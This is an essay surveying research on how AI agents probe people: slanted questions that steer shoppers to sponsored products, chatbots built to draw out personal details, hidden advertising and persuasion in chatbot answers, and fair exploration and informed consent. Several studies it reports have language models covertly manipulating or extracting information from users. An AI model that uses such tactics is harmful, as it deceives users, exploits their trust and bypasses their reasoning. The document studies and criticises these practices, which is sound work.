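Health researchers have measured how much questionnaires change behaviour by randomly choosing who receives one and comparing what the two groups then do. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 such trials with about 104,000 people, on behaviour such as flossing and attending screening. On average, asking questions shifted behaviour by 0.06 standard deviations, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 52%. Even that may be too high, because the six trials with preregistered plans showed no effect, while the other 37 averaged 0.09, and the review found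 signs of publication bias. An earlier review of 116 published tests, *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015), put the effect of asking people about their intentions at 0.24, with larger effects for behaviour that is easy or socially desirable.

A single neutral question about a familiar subject probably does little to change a person's views. The risk of changing them is greater when the person has no settled view. *DimSteer* (2026) describes Slovic's argument that people often form their preferences on the spot, from the options and trade-offs in front of them. A whole conversation may also have more effect than a single question. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards a more personal focus.

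A question can also change how carefully people check the answer they get, without changing their preference. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with a chatbot. Half received a recommendation straight away, and half first answered two questions about what they wanted. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one task, the user had to install a smart lock within a week, and the chatbot asked whether they would rather fit it themselves or hire someone. A recommendation could respect that preference and still miss the deadline.

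People who had answered questions spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept errors in parts of the decision that the questions had covered than in other parts. They also felt better understood, but didn't trust the assistant more in general. Because their recommendations reflected their answers, the study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit. Either way, a traveller who has just said that speed matters may overlook that the fast flight lands after the meeting starts.

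### Why the same glance can mean two things

Reactivity also makes observations harder to interpret. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that may need its driver to take over. The driver is watching a film when the car comes to unfamiliar roadworks. The car asks the driver to stop the film and watch the road, and the driver looks up briefly and says, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the situation, or may just be doing what the car asked.

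Suppose 90% of drivers who are following the road glance at the blocked lane without being asked, and so do 10% of those absorbed in a film. If the car starts with an estimate of 50% that the driver is paying attention, a glance should raise it to 90%. Now suppose the car asks drivers to look, and 98% of the attentive ones and 90% of the others do. A glance should then raise the estimate only to 52%. If the car used the first set of figures after asking, its estimate would be far too high, and it might hand control to someone who isn't ready.

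Feng distinguishes revealed behaviour, which reflects a state that already existed, from induced behaviour, which the prompt brought about. Induced attention can be real, since a driver who looks up when prompted may begin to understand the roadworks. Whether the driver is ready now matters most, and the car could check this by asking which lane is open. But answering takes attention and time the driver needs to take over. Feng cites test-track research in which conversation changed how sleepy the drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but which did not establish whether they took over any better.

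Existing models of drivers can still be useful. If a model's inputs already include whatever distinguishes prompted drivers from unprompted ones, fitting it to new data may be enough. Engineers would need records of what the car said and when it stayed silent, because a car that prompts only its most responsive drivers will make prompting look more effective than it is. They would also have to test the model on both new drivers and new ways of prompting. Feng reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment, so how often such errors cause dangerous handovers remains unknown.

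### Honest answers to slanted questions

An agent can also steer the outcome without changing the person's preferences or saying anything false. Suppose a user choosing a flight cares mostly about price, a little about speed and hardly at all about meals. The assistant earns commission on an expensive direct flight, so it asks, "Which matters more to you, speed or meals?" The user truthfully answers "speed", and the assistant recommends the direct flight, which fits everything the user has said.

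Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether a question can steer simulated shoppers toward a sponsored product. One language model asked the question, and another, acting as the shopper, chose between two products without knowing which one had a sponsor. After neutral questions, the shopper chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases. When Li told the questioner to leave out the rival product's main strength, this rose to 28 of 40. Twelve shoppers ended up with a worse product than after a neutral question, and none ended up with a better one.

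Merely telling the questioner that the platform would profit from one product changed no choices. The experiment shows that slanted questions can steer choices, but gives no reason to think that models slant their questions unprompted. Such steering also seems easy to miss. A third model, which judged whether the recommendation agreed with the conversation, approved all 20 of the slanted cases it checked. The problem showed up only in a separate score for whether the question had covered the important trade-off.

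The slanted question fails Ward and colleagues' test for a probe, though it looks like a preference query. The assistant would ask it even if it already knew the user's preferences, because it wants to use the answer as a justification. The question still counts as manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition if the assistant chose it to keep the user from weighing the price.

### Chatbots that draw out personal details

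An agent uses a covert probe to learn something, but the person doesn't know the probe's purpose and couldn't reasonably be expected to guess it. The person may still be aware of the question itself. For example, someone who answers a friendly chatbot's question about their job may not know that the chatbot's main purpose is to collect such details.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three language models with one of four strategies. Chatbots with the benign strategy just talked. Those with the direct strategy openly asked for personal information, and those with the user-benefit strategy helped with whatever the person wanted before asking. The reciprocal strategy added sympathy, reassurance and stories about other people's experiences. Participants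 knew they were in a study of chatbots, but learned its full purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data.

People disclosed the most to the direct and user-benefit chatbots, with no significant difference between the two. They disclosed less to the reciprocal chatbot and almost nothing to the benign one. With the largest language model, 39 of 40 people disclosed something personal to the user-benefit chatbot, and they responded to 84% of the personal questions. With the reciprocal chatbot, 40 of 43 people disclosed something personal, and they responded to 88%. The researchers also showed 50 other people an optional form that promised a more personal service in return for their details, and only 12 gave any.

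People were much less suspicious of the reciprocal chatbot than of the other two that sought information. They considered it less of a privacy risk, and trusted it about as much as the benign one. They also lied to it less. Zhan and colleagues identified 40 people in a sample who had given false details. Of these, 16 had talked to the direct chatbot and 17 to the user-benefit one, but only 4 to the reciprocal one and 3 to the benign one. People expressed discomfort with the questions in 34% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefit one. No one reported any with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few found its stories inauthentic.

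The benign chatbot rarely asked for personal information, so its low total mostly shows that people don't volunteer much. The other three are more useful to compare because they asked about equally often, so the way they asked probably explains why people judged them so differently. Much of what people disclosed was ordinary, such as their age, hobbies and country. They also talked to the chatbot only once, and some may have trusted it because a university was running the study.

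Still, the results point to a bad incentive. People can protect themselves from intrusive questions by giving false answers, so an agent that values accurate answers has a reason to choose the strategy that makes people feel safe, whether or not they are. A user's comfort is therefore weak evidence that a probe is fair.

### Advertisements inside the answer

Chatbots can use what they learn about people to sell them things. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that estimated each user's interests, demographics and personality from what they typed, then worked a related product into its replies. Most of this profiling was passive inference. A product mention would become a probe if the system made it partly to see how the user reacted.

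Each of the 179 participants used a chatbot that showed no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Even when the advertisements were labelled, about half the participants didn't notice any. With the stronger of the two language models, people rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful when it advertised than when it didn't, perhaps because the product names looked like sources. Once the researchers explained what the chatbot might have been doing, many participants called the practice manipulative or intrusive. Some had tried to stop the advertisements by telling the chatbot they weren't interested, but hardly anyone opened the notice behind the label. There were only about 30 people in each group, and the chatbot advertised whenever it could, so the study is weak evidence of how people would react to occasional advertisements.

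Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people actually chose. They randomly marked a fifth of a catalogue of e-books as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick one to receive. The last column below shows how accurately people identified the promoted books afterwards. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

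| How the service promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

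If people had chosen at random, they would have picked promoted options 20% of the time. Switching from search to chat made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade people. When the chatbot hid its persuasion, people chose promoted options about a third less often, but the promotion was much harder to spot. The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, so telling people about persuasion doesn't necessarily protect them from it.

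Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the money. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest, and participants had little to regret. People might feel differently if a company promoted whatever earned it the most.

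According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google added advertisements to its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper finds that users can defeat sponsored recommendations by asking for a table, but this is most useful to people who already suspect that the chatbot is steering them.

### Measuring manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether those tactics work. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a question about public policy, investment or food supplements. Some read cards that favoured one side, while others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in some conversations, and in the rest gave it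 only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

In the conversations about policy, the researchers used another language model to check replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt and false claims of urgency. At least one tactic was found in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told the replying model to use them, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. The replying model had a hidden goal in both cases, so the 8.8% is not an estimate for everyday use.

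Using more of these tactics didn't reliably change more minds. On policy, both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards on several measures, but neither was clearly more persuasive than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, but may not have caused it. The model was most effective on investments and least on health. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure manipulative methods and harmful results separately.

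Both measurements could miss a covert probe. The lie about the last seat would count as false scarcity, but a sympathetic question about someone's job uses none of the eight tactics. And an agent that is only gathering information may not change anyone's beliefs or choices. DeepMind's summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, which would leave out such a probe. The full paper treats trying to bypass someone's reasoning as wrong even if the attempt fails. That can cover probes that leave every choice unchanged, but the paper doesn't say which kinds of concealment count.

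### A loyalty test, a sting, a sales pitch and a fake outage

A covert probe might be wrong because it hides its purpose, gives the person a false belief, or tempts them, or because of how somebody uses the answer. We can find out which of these matters by changing the details of a few familiar cases.

A woman calls a friend at four in the morning, tells him her car has broken down, and asks for a lift. The car is fine, and she only wants to know whether he would come. Few people would object if the car really had broken down and she was also curious about his loyalty, even if she kept that curiosity secret. The test is therefore objectionable mainly because it gives him a false belief. Deciding never to act on the result wouldn't make the lie acceptable, and he would still have got out of bed for nothing. The test may also weaken the loyalty it is meant to measure, because he may be less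 willing to help next time if he discovers it. Researchers who argued with Reddit users under invented identities also relied on a false belief.

When a police officer poses as a buyer of stolen bicycles, the operation involves as much secrecy and deception as the loyalty test, yet many people would accept it if the target already sells stolen bicycles. They would object if the officer spent weeks pressing a reluctant man with debts, raising his offer until the man stole one. This is entrapment, which means inducing someone to commit a crime they would not otherwise have committed. People object to the temptation, which also weakens the evidence. Suppose that 1% of passers-by are bicycle thieves, and that 90% of thieves would take an unlocked bicycle left as bait. If the bait tempts one in 1,000 of the others, about 90% of the people it catches are thieves. If it tempts one in 20, only 15%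 are. In a police operation, a wrong conclusion can send someone to prison. A company's travel assistant would make a similar mistake if it offered employees a forbidden upgrade to find out who was dishonest, since the result would also depend on how tempting the upgrade was.

A salesperson brings out the most expensive coat first to see how the customer reacts. This creates no false belief, and most customers can guess the purpose. The customer loses almost nothing if the salesperson then fetches coats in the right price range, but has good reason to feel cheated if the salesperson quotes a higher price because the customer looked eager. The travel assistant's offer of the fast flight is much the same, but people expect a salesperson to have interests of their own, and may assume that a personal assistant works only for them. They could therefore miss a purpose in an app that they would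 recognize in a shop.

Suppose an online service pretends to be down to see how long a user will wait. As with the invented breakdown, much of what is wrong is the false belief. If the service had really failed and the company merely counted who came back, this would be passive inference. But users still couldn't get in if the company truthfully announced that it had switched the service off as a test, so the burden on them is an objection separate from the deception.

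Stewart (2016), in *Facebook accused of 'crashing' its Android app*, summarises a report in The Information, a technology publication, alleging that Facebook had deliberately made its app crash for long periods several years earlier to find out when users would give up on Facebook. An unnamed source said that they never did, and switched to the mobile website instead. We can't be sure that the test happened as described. Even if it did, the result would be hard to interpret, because users may have returned out of loyalty or because their friends were nowhere else.

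Secrecy alone doesn't make a probe wrong in any of these cases, but it makes the other wrongs harder to prevent, because people who don't know about a probe can't refuse it or correct a false conclusion drawn from it.

### Can a covert probe be harmless?

Some covert probes seem to do no harm. Someone planning a surprise party for a friend might casually ask her whether she likes lemon cake. A travel assistant might vary whether it mentions the price or the departure time first, to see which the user asks about. Neither probe creates a harmful false belief or puts the person under pressure, and in both cases the person benefits from the answer. Revealing the purpose would spoil the party, and explaining every small variation would take up more of the traveller's time than the variations do. If this is right, a complete ban on covert probes would protect people from very little and make some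 services worse.

But an assistant differs from the party planner in ways that weaken the comparison. The planner knows her friend well, asks once, and will reveal the secret on the day, whereas an assistant can repeat its probes for years, combine the answers into a detailed profile and never reveal any of it. Its prediction that the user wouldn't mind comes from the same incomplete user model it is trying to improve. A lack of complaints wouldn't prove the probes acceptable, since people were also comfortable with Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbot. And a probe that is harmless to most people may still harm some, especially if a model learns which users are susceptible.

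These concerns don't make the lemon cake question wrong, but they do suggest that an agent needs a stronger justification for a probe the person will never find out about. The travel assistant could say once that it sometimes changes the order of details to learn what a user cares about, and let the user see what it has concluded. The probe would then no longer be covert, because users could guess why the order had changed. The assistant could still learn from it without announcing each change. The same approach wouldn't make a fake outage acceptable. If a company warned people that some of its error messages were tests, the false ones would still deceive them, and they would begin to doubt the real ones.

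## What probing costs people and who pays

Even an honest probe burdens a person by taking time, attention or money, and sometimes by creating risk or reducing privacy or trust. So far the travel assistant has treated this burden as a single number, such as 0.5 for a question, and subtracted it from the value of what it learns. Somebody has to estimate that number, and the subtraction makes less sense if one person bears the burden and another gets the benefit.

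### What people give up

To measure how much attention a robot's questions take, Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, had 30 students keep ten words in mind while they walked to a workstation and a robot fetched the pen they needed there. In 15 trials per student, the robot asked where they were going. The students recalled about as many words with questions (74.9% to 75.8% on average, depending on the kind of question) as in a trial without them (75.3%). But they rated the robot as less helpful when it asked, often by less than one point on a five-point scale. They also found it more distracting when it asked "What station are you going to?", though not clearly more distracting when it asked a yes-or-no question.

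The trial without questions always came first, so boredom may explain part of the drop in ratings. The robot also brought the right pen no matter what the students answered, so their answers could never improve the result, and the study measures only the drawbacks of asking.

Each question and answer took about five seconds. A delay that short matters only if, say, the last cheap seat sells out in the meantime. The lower ratings may matter more, because people who think less of an agent may stop answering it carefully. Willison, for example, trusted Anthropic less after its pricing test.

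Financial losses are easier to measure than the harm from disclosing personal information. In Instacart's price tests, the price of the same basket varied by about 7%. The harm from disclosure depends on who gets the details later, so Zhan and colleagues could count how many people told a chatbot something personal, but not measure how much doing so would harm them.

Some probes carry physical risk. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) discusses warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients. A wrong dose can do severe harm, so a program that tries out doses to learn which one works puts patients in danger. The study used existing patient records, so it exposed nobody to this risk and didn't measure injuries.

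### Putting a price on an interruption

To weigh an interruption against what an agent learns, a designer needs to express both in the same unit. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, used dollars. They asked people what they would pay to avoid a disruption, such as a phone call, in different states of attention. A program then estimates the person's current state from their computer activity, their calendar, a microphone and a camera, and calculates the expected cost of interruption:

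ECI = Σ p(Aⱼ | E) · u(D, Aⱼ).

Here p(Aⱼ | E) is the probability of state Aⱼ given the evidence E, and u(D, Aⱼ) is the price the person put on disruption D in that state. Suppose a traveller would pay $4 to avoid a question while concentrating and $0.50 at other times. If there is a 30% chance that the traveller is concentrating, the expected cost of asking is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.50 = $1.55. The assistant should not ask a question that would improve the booking by only $1.

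Horvitz and Apacible tested their models on two people, who watched five hours of video of themselves at work and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. The models were right 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other, while always guessing the most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. The models would probably do worse on a new day, because the two-second segments used for testing were picked at random from the same recordings as the training segments. One person's 9,384 segments contained only 202 changes of level, so most test segments were seconds away from a training segment with the same level.

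The models also transferred badly. When the researchers tested each person's model on the other person, the two models were right only 28% and 32% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A new user would therefore have to supply some labels. *BusyBody* collects them by interrupting people from time to time to ask how interruptible they are. Each of these questions is itself a probe, so an agent that learns this way how much its questions disturb people has to ask more of them. *Bayesphone* describes a method that needs fewer interruptions, in which people go through a list of their meetings, mark how interruptible they will be in each, and say what they would pay to avoid a call at each level.

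How much a person would pay to avoid an interruption also depends on how much money they have. A student might pay $1 and a banker $20, although both dislike it equally. An assistant that used these amounts to decide which of them to interrupt would choose the student.

### A cost that rises after each question

A second question straight after the first is more annoying than one an hour later. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, give a cooking robot a cost of asking that is highest just after a question and then falls in a straight line to a minimum:

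C = C_max − (C_max − C_min) · Δt / T while Δt < T, and C = C_min after that.

Δt is the time since the last question, and T is how long the cost takes to reach its minimum. The robot asks a question when

H > C · log n,

where H is the entropy of its belief about the person's goal and n is the number of goals it considers plausible. Since log n is the highest entropy that n goals can have, the robot asks when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum, is greater than C.

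Suppose the travel assistant uses this rule with invented settings: C_max = 0.9, C_min = 0.3 and T = 60 seconds. Four flights are equally likely to be the one the user wants, so the entropy is 2 bits. The assistant asks whether speed or price matters more. The user's answer changes the probabilities to 45% each for two flights and 5% each for the other two, which lowers the entropy to 1.47 bits.

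| Time | C | Threshold (C × 2 bits) | Uncertainty (bits) | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recent question | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Just after the first question | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.47 | No |
| 10 seconds after | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.47 | No |
| 20 seconds after | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.47 | Yes |

The threshold drops below 1.47 bits after about 17 seconds, and the assistant then asks its second question, perhaps whether the user prefers to leave in the morning or the evening. But if the user has mentioned a dinner in Lisbon on Thursday by then, the assistant might be 85% sure of one flight, with 5% for each of the others. That leaves 0.85 bits of uncertainty, so the assistant waits about 48 seconds in total before asking. During the delay, it may infer enough passively to make the second question unnecessary.

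The rule leaves out much of what makes an interruption burdensome, and treats it the same whether the cook is idle or pouring boiling water. Ghose and colleagues also say that the robot should ask only if the expected information gain is worth the interruption, but the rule depends on how uncertain the robot is now. A very uncertain robot will therefore ask even if its best question would teach it almost nothing.

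### Comparing life with and without the robot

A count of questions also misses other burdens, such as the work of undoing an agent's mistakes. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, propose a broader measure, which compares what happens when a robot is present with what would have happened without it. V is the total value of the goals the person completes, and C is the total cost of the actions that the person and the robot take. The robot's effect is

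ΔV = V(with robot) − V(without robot),

ΔC = C(with robot) − C(without robot),

and its net value is ΔV − ΔC.

Suppose a traveller alone would spend 3 points of effort to find a flight worth 8 points. With the assistant, they spend 0.5 answering a question and 0.5 correcting a date, and get a flight worth 9. The change in value, ΔV, is 1 and the change in effort, ΔC, is −2, so the assistant's net value is ΔV − ΔC = 3. If the assistant also books an unwanted hotel that takes 4 points of effort to cancel, ΔC becomes 2 and the net value falls to −1.

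Patel and Chernova used this measure on simulated household robots that learn people's routines by watching and then move objects to where people will need them. Earlier tests of such robots used recordings of people, who couldn't react to the robot. Patel and Chernova had a language model play the person, who could accept a move, undo it or carry the object somewhere else. One earlier method scored 0.677 out of 1 on recordings and 0.002 when the person could react. It added a net 160 actions for every 100 the person would have taken alone.

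Their own method saved a net 17.7 actions per 100, but for another 11.7 the person had to fetch the object from where the robot had wrongly put it. If each of these fetches took more extra effort than about 1.5 ordinary actions, the person would be better off without the robot. The researchers didn't measure that extra effort, and they assumed that all other actions took the same effort.

This comparison can show whether a robot is worth having. To judge a single question, we would need to compare how the robot does with and without asking it, because a robot that saves someone an hour overall can still waste a minute of their time with a needless question. The formula also includes only the burden on one person, so a robot could score well by making work for the neighbours.

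### When one person pays and another benefits

The usual argument for probing is that a probe is justified if its expected benefit is greater than its burden, which is the rule the travel assistant has followed so far. It assumes that both fall on the same person. They do in the everyday choices that make the rule seem obvious, such as putting up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a toothache. When they fall on different people, the rule would also justify taking 0.5 points from one traveller to give 4.5 to another, which needs a separate defence even though the total rises. The argument also doesn't establish that anyone has given permission.

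Even an ordinary question can help some people and leave others worse off. Suppose 60% of travellers prefer speed and the rest prefer a low price, and an assistant would book the fast flight for everyone if it didn't ask. A right booking is worth 10 points to a traveller, a wrong one is worth 0, being asked takes away 0.5, and travellers answer correctly 95% of the time. Asking raises the average result from 6 to 9. Travellers who prefer a low price go from 0 to 9, but those who prefer speed, who would have got the right flight anyway, drop from 10 to 9. This may well be fair, but if the assistant tells everyone that the question is for their own benefit, that is true for only 40% of them.

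### How one group can make another worse off

The people burdened by probing and the people who benefit from it can overlap less when a system learns from many users. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as an externality, an unwanted side effect that one party's presence has on another. Without future users, the system would have no reason to give the current user anything but the option that looks best.

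They show that a similar effect can arise between groups. In their example, a program sends travellers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of travellers, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority, the other 5%, can reach only the bottom bridge, but one in twenty of them can reach both. The program can therefore choose the bridge for one traveller in 400.

The program uses LinUCB, a standard algorithm that scores each option by its average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program gains experience with that option. When the majority is present, the program has a lot of data on the top bridge, so it tends to send travellers with a choice over the bottom one. When it serves only the minority, it has more data on the bottom bridge and tends to send them over the top. The majority's presence therefore makes the minority worse off if the top bridge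 is faster and better off if the bottom bridge is faster.

The theorem bounds the part of the expected regret that falls on the minority. The bridges have average rewards of 1/2 and 1/2 − 1/√T, where T is the total number of travellers. If the top bridge is better, the minority's regret stays below a constant when LinUCB serves only them, but grows at least in proportion to √T when it serves everyone. If the bottom bridge is better, the two results swap. If each bridge is equally likely to be better, every algorithm leaves the minority with regret of at least order √T. So no algorithm can guarantee the minority roughly the lower of LinUCB's two regrets in every case.

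The losses in this example are small. With a million travellers, the rewards differ by 0.001 and about 2,500 people have a choice, so sending all of them the wrong way would lose 2.5 points in total. Baek and Farias point out that the harm depends on fixing the number of travellers in advance and making the gap between the bridges' rewards correspondingly small. If the gap stays the same while the number of travellers grows without limit, then in the long run the majority can help the minority but not harm it. Early travellers are still harmed, though their losses become a negligible share of the total.

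Sometimes exploration is unnecessary. A greedy program always picks the option that looks best, so it never gives one user a worse-looking option to gather information for another. But it may never try the better option, as with the two orders of flights. Raghavan and colleagues prove that this risk largely disappears if the options vary enough from user to user. In their model, which adds small random changes to each option's features, a greedy program that updates in batches has almost the lowest average regret possible, apart from logarithmic factors. The harm from the majority's presence also almost disappears. If fares and flight times changed so much that the best-looking flight was sometimes fast and sometimes cheap, a travel assistant might see reactions to both kinds without arranging a test.

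### Letting other people explore

Later users can benefit from exploration without doing any themselves. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) calculates how much this saves them. In the basic model, several people choose repeatedly among the same options, and each option has the same average reward for everyone. The regret of someone who learns alone grows at least as fast as log t over t rounds, but a free rider who watches that person can keep their own regret below a constant, however many rounds there are.

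This works if the free rider sees the other person's choices and rewards, and that person has very probably tried every option at least γ ln t times, where γ depends on how far apart the two best options are. If the other person's total loss is very likely to stay small compared with the number of rounds, the free rider can copy whatever that person has chosen most often, without seeing the rewards.

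Free riding is harder when people's tastes differ. Suppose everyone gives their own weights to features such as speed and price. A free rider who knows the others' weights, choices and rewards can still keep regret constant if their own weights are a suitable combination of the others' and the others try every option often enough. If the free rider doesn't know either the weights or the rewards, their regret may have to grow with log t as well. Travellers can't normally see any of this information about each other, but a company whose assistant serves thousands of people can, and it can use what earlier users disclosed to turn every newcomer into a free rider.

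Free riding adds nothing to the explorer's losses. The objection is that it leaves the burden uneven, and a system can make it more uneven by trying to keep the total low. In an example from Baek and Farias, groups A and B can both use a shared option, and each also has a better option of its own. Suppose the shared option is worth 3, A's own option 5 and B's 9. The program is given the values of the two private options but has to try the shared one to determine that it is worse. A loses 2 points per trial and B loses 6, so the total loss is lowest if the program runs every trial on A, the group with the poorer alternative. Baek and Farias prove that, under broad conditions, the policies with the lowest long-run total regret leave at least one group no better off than if it had learned alone.

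Their alternative measures each group's gain compared with learning alone and maximises the product of these gains, so no group is left without a gain. In their calculations for warfarin dosing, when they divided patients into three groups by race, the smallest gain rose from 7.6 to 24.6 and the total gain fell by only 0.8%, although one group's gain dropped from 69.2 to 49.4. When they divided patients by age, the total fell by about 6%.

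### A regular user, a one-time user and a passing driver

A traveller who will use the assistant for ten trips answers a question about speed and price. Answering imposes a burden of 0.5 points on the traveller and has an expected benefit of 45 points for the same person. If the estimates are right, the benefit justifies asking the question.

Another traveller books once and never returns, and sees the cheap flight first because a bandit algorithm is still exploring. This lowers the average chance of a booking from 62% to 48%, and only later users gain from what the algorithm learns. The company could reply that this traveller also benefited from earlier users. If the algorithm had learned nothing from them and ordered the flights at random, a new user's chance of booking would be 55%. If it now uses the better order 95% of the time, the chance is about 61%. Even a one-time user is therefore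 better off, before the algorithm picks an order, than with no shared learning. But this defence doesn't cover the first users, who have no earlier users to benefit from, or a group that gets most of the trials.

A platform can also explore without making anyone worse off, on average, than if they had chosen for themselves, as in Slivkins's example of the two hotels. The argument in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) assumes that people reason correctly about probabilities, are indifferent to risk and trust the platform to follow its stated policy. Some people will still end up in a bad hotel. A company could compensate them, but Mansour and colleagues point out that payment doesn't fully make up for a bad outcome in a medical trial.

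The driver next to a probing robot car has a stronger complaint. With the scores used earlier, an attentive driver loses about 1.2 points on average from a nudge. The car's formula rewards information and its own driving, and has no separate term for the other driver's loss. A distracted driver may benefit if the car notices and backs away, but an attentive one gets nothing. Human drivers also impose on each other when they merge, but they all need to merge sometimes, so the favours roughly even out. This driver may never own such a car or meet one again. Adding the driver's loss to the formula would make the car nudge less often, but the driver still wouldn't be compensated for the remaining nudges.

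### The cost of not asking

An agent that doesn't probe may keep acting on wrong guesses, and those burden people too. In 967 simulated meals, Ghose and colleagues' robot averaged 4.90 mistakes per meal when it asked nothing. When it could ask, it averaged about two questions per meal and made 4.10 mistakes with a small language model and 3.12 with a larger one. With the small model, it needed about two and a half questions to avoid one mistake. When the researchers gave the robot a complete list of recipes and many ways to cook each one, it made only 0.12 mistakes per meal without asking. Asking 1.23 questions per meal removed these, which is about ten questions per mistake. Ten questions are too many to keep a robot from fetching the wrong spoon, but worth asking to avoid an allergic reaction. The cooks were simulated, so the study can't show how much real ones would have minded the questions.

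Guessing instead of asking also harms users unevenly, and mostly harms those whose tastes differ from earlier users'. If the assistant never asks and books the fast flight for everyone, the 40% who prefer a low price get the wrong flight every time. Over ten trips, each of them loses 100 points, while one question would have taken only 0.5 points from each user. People whose tastes match the default may never notice the problem.

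This is a good reason to ask the traveller, but a weaker one for nudging the driver. It assumes that the agent must either probe or act on a poor guess, but the agent can often wait, keep watching or leave the choice to the person. The robot car can stay in its lane and leave extra room until it knows more. This may delay its passenger by a few seconds, but the passenger is also the one who benefits from the trip.

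## Informed consent

An agent may need a person's consent to probe them even when the benefits outweigh the burdens. A dentist who is sure that a filling would do more good than harm still has to ask before drilling. Researchers who study people follow a similar rule, informed consent, which means that a person must agree freely and understand what the researchers will do, why, and how to refuse.

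### What makes consent valid

The best-known account of the standard is the Belmont Report, which a US national commission completed in 1979 and the US health department publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*. Under it, researchers must disclose what they plan to do, why, and the risks and expected benefits. They must make sure people understand this, taking more care when the risks are greater. Agreement must be voluntary, so researchers can't obtain it through threats or excessive rewards. People must be free to withdraw at any time.

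Suppose the travel company wants to vary the order of flights for a month to learn what travellers prefer. To meet the disclosure requirement, it could tell users that the assistant will sometimes list first a flight it doesn't expect them to want, and that this may lead to a worse booking. "We may personalise your experience" would disclose almost nothing. Even a full explanation won't inform users if it is on page 30 of a document they don't read. An employee whose firm requires them to use this assistant has little choice about consenting if it won't work until they agree. To make withdrawal possible, the company would need a setting that stops the tests and leaves the rest of the service running.

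The standard was a response to atrocities. The trials of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners produced the Nuremberg Code of 1947, the model for many later codes. The commission also cited the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers withheld effective treatment from poor black men to continue observing untreated syphilis.

Court cases about medical treatment also contributed to the idea of informed consent. The encyclopedia article *Informed Consent* explains that the law of battery treats touching a patient without permission as a wrong in itself, whereas a negligence claim succeeds only if the patient was harmed. Similarly, some people object to any user experiment done without permission, while others object only to experiments that hurt somebody.

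Reordering a list of flights is very different from the Tuskegee study. The commission also expressly declined to make policy on social experiments, because their problems might differ from those of medical and behavioural research. Anyone who wants to hold software agents to the same standard therefore has to justify it.

### Why an agent might need permission

The argument has three premises:

1. An agent that acts on a person in order to learn from their reaction uses that person as a source of data.
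2. Using a person as a source of data requires their permission.
3. Accepting terms of service does not give that permission.

If all three are true, an agent may not probe people who have only clicked "I agree" when they opened an account.

One objection to the first premise is that learning is often just part of helping. A doctor who presses on a sore stomach to see where it hurts isn't using the patient as a source of data in any troubling sense, and the same is true of an assistant that asks a user whether speed or price matters more for a trip. The Belmont Report draws a similar line between practice, which aims only at the good of the individual, and research, which aims at general knowledge.

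But patients have to agree to an examination too, and agents often serve a person and do research on them at the same time. The answer that helps an agent book today's flight may also help the company predict what other travellers will pay. The commission's rule for mixed cases was that any element of research requires a review. The first premise therefore holds for most probes by commercial agents, but it has little moral weight when only the person probed will benefit from the answer.

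The second premise seems too broad, because people probe each other every day without asking permission, and it would often be absurd to ask. For example, a host offers a second helping to find out whether a guest is still hungry, and a new colleague makes a joke to see who laughs.

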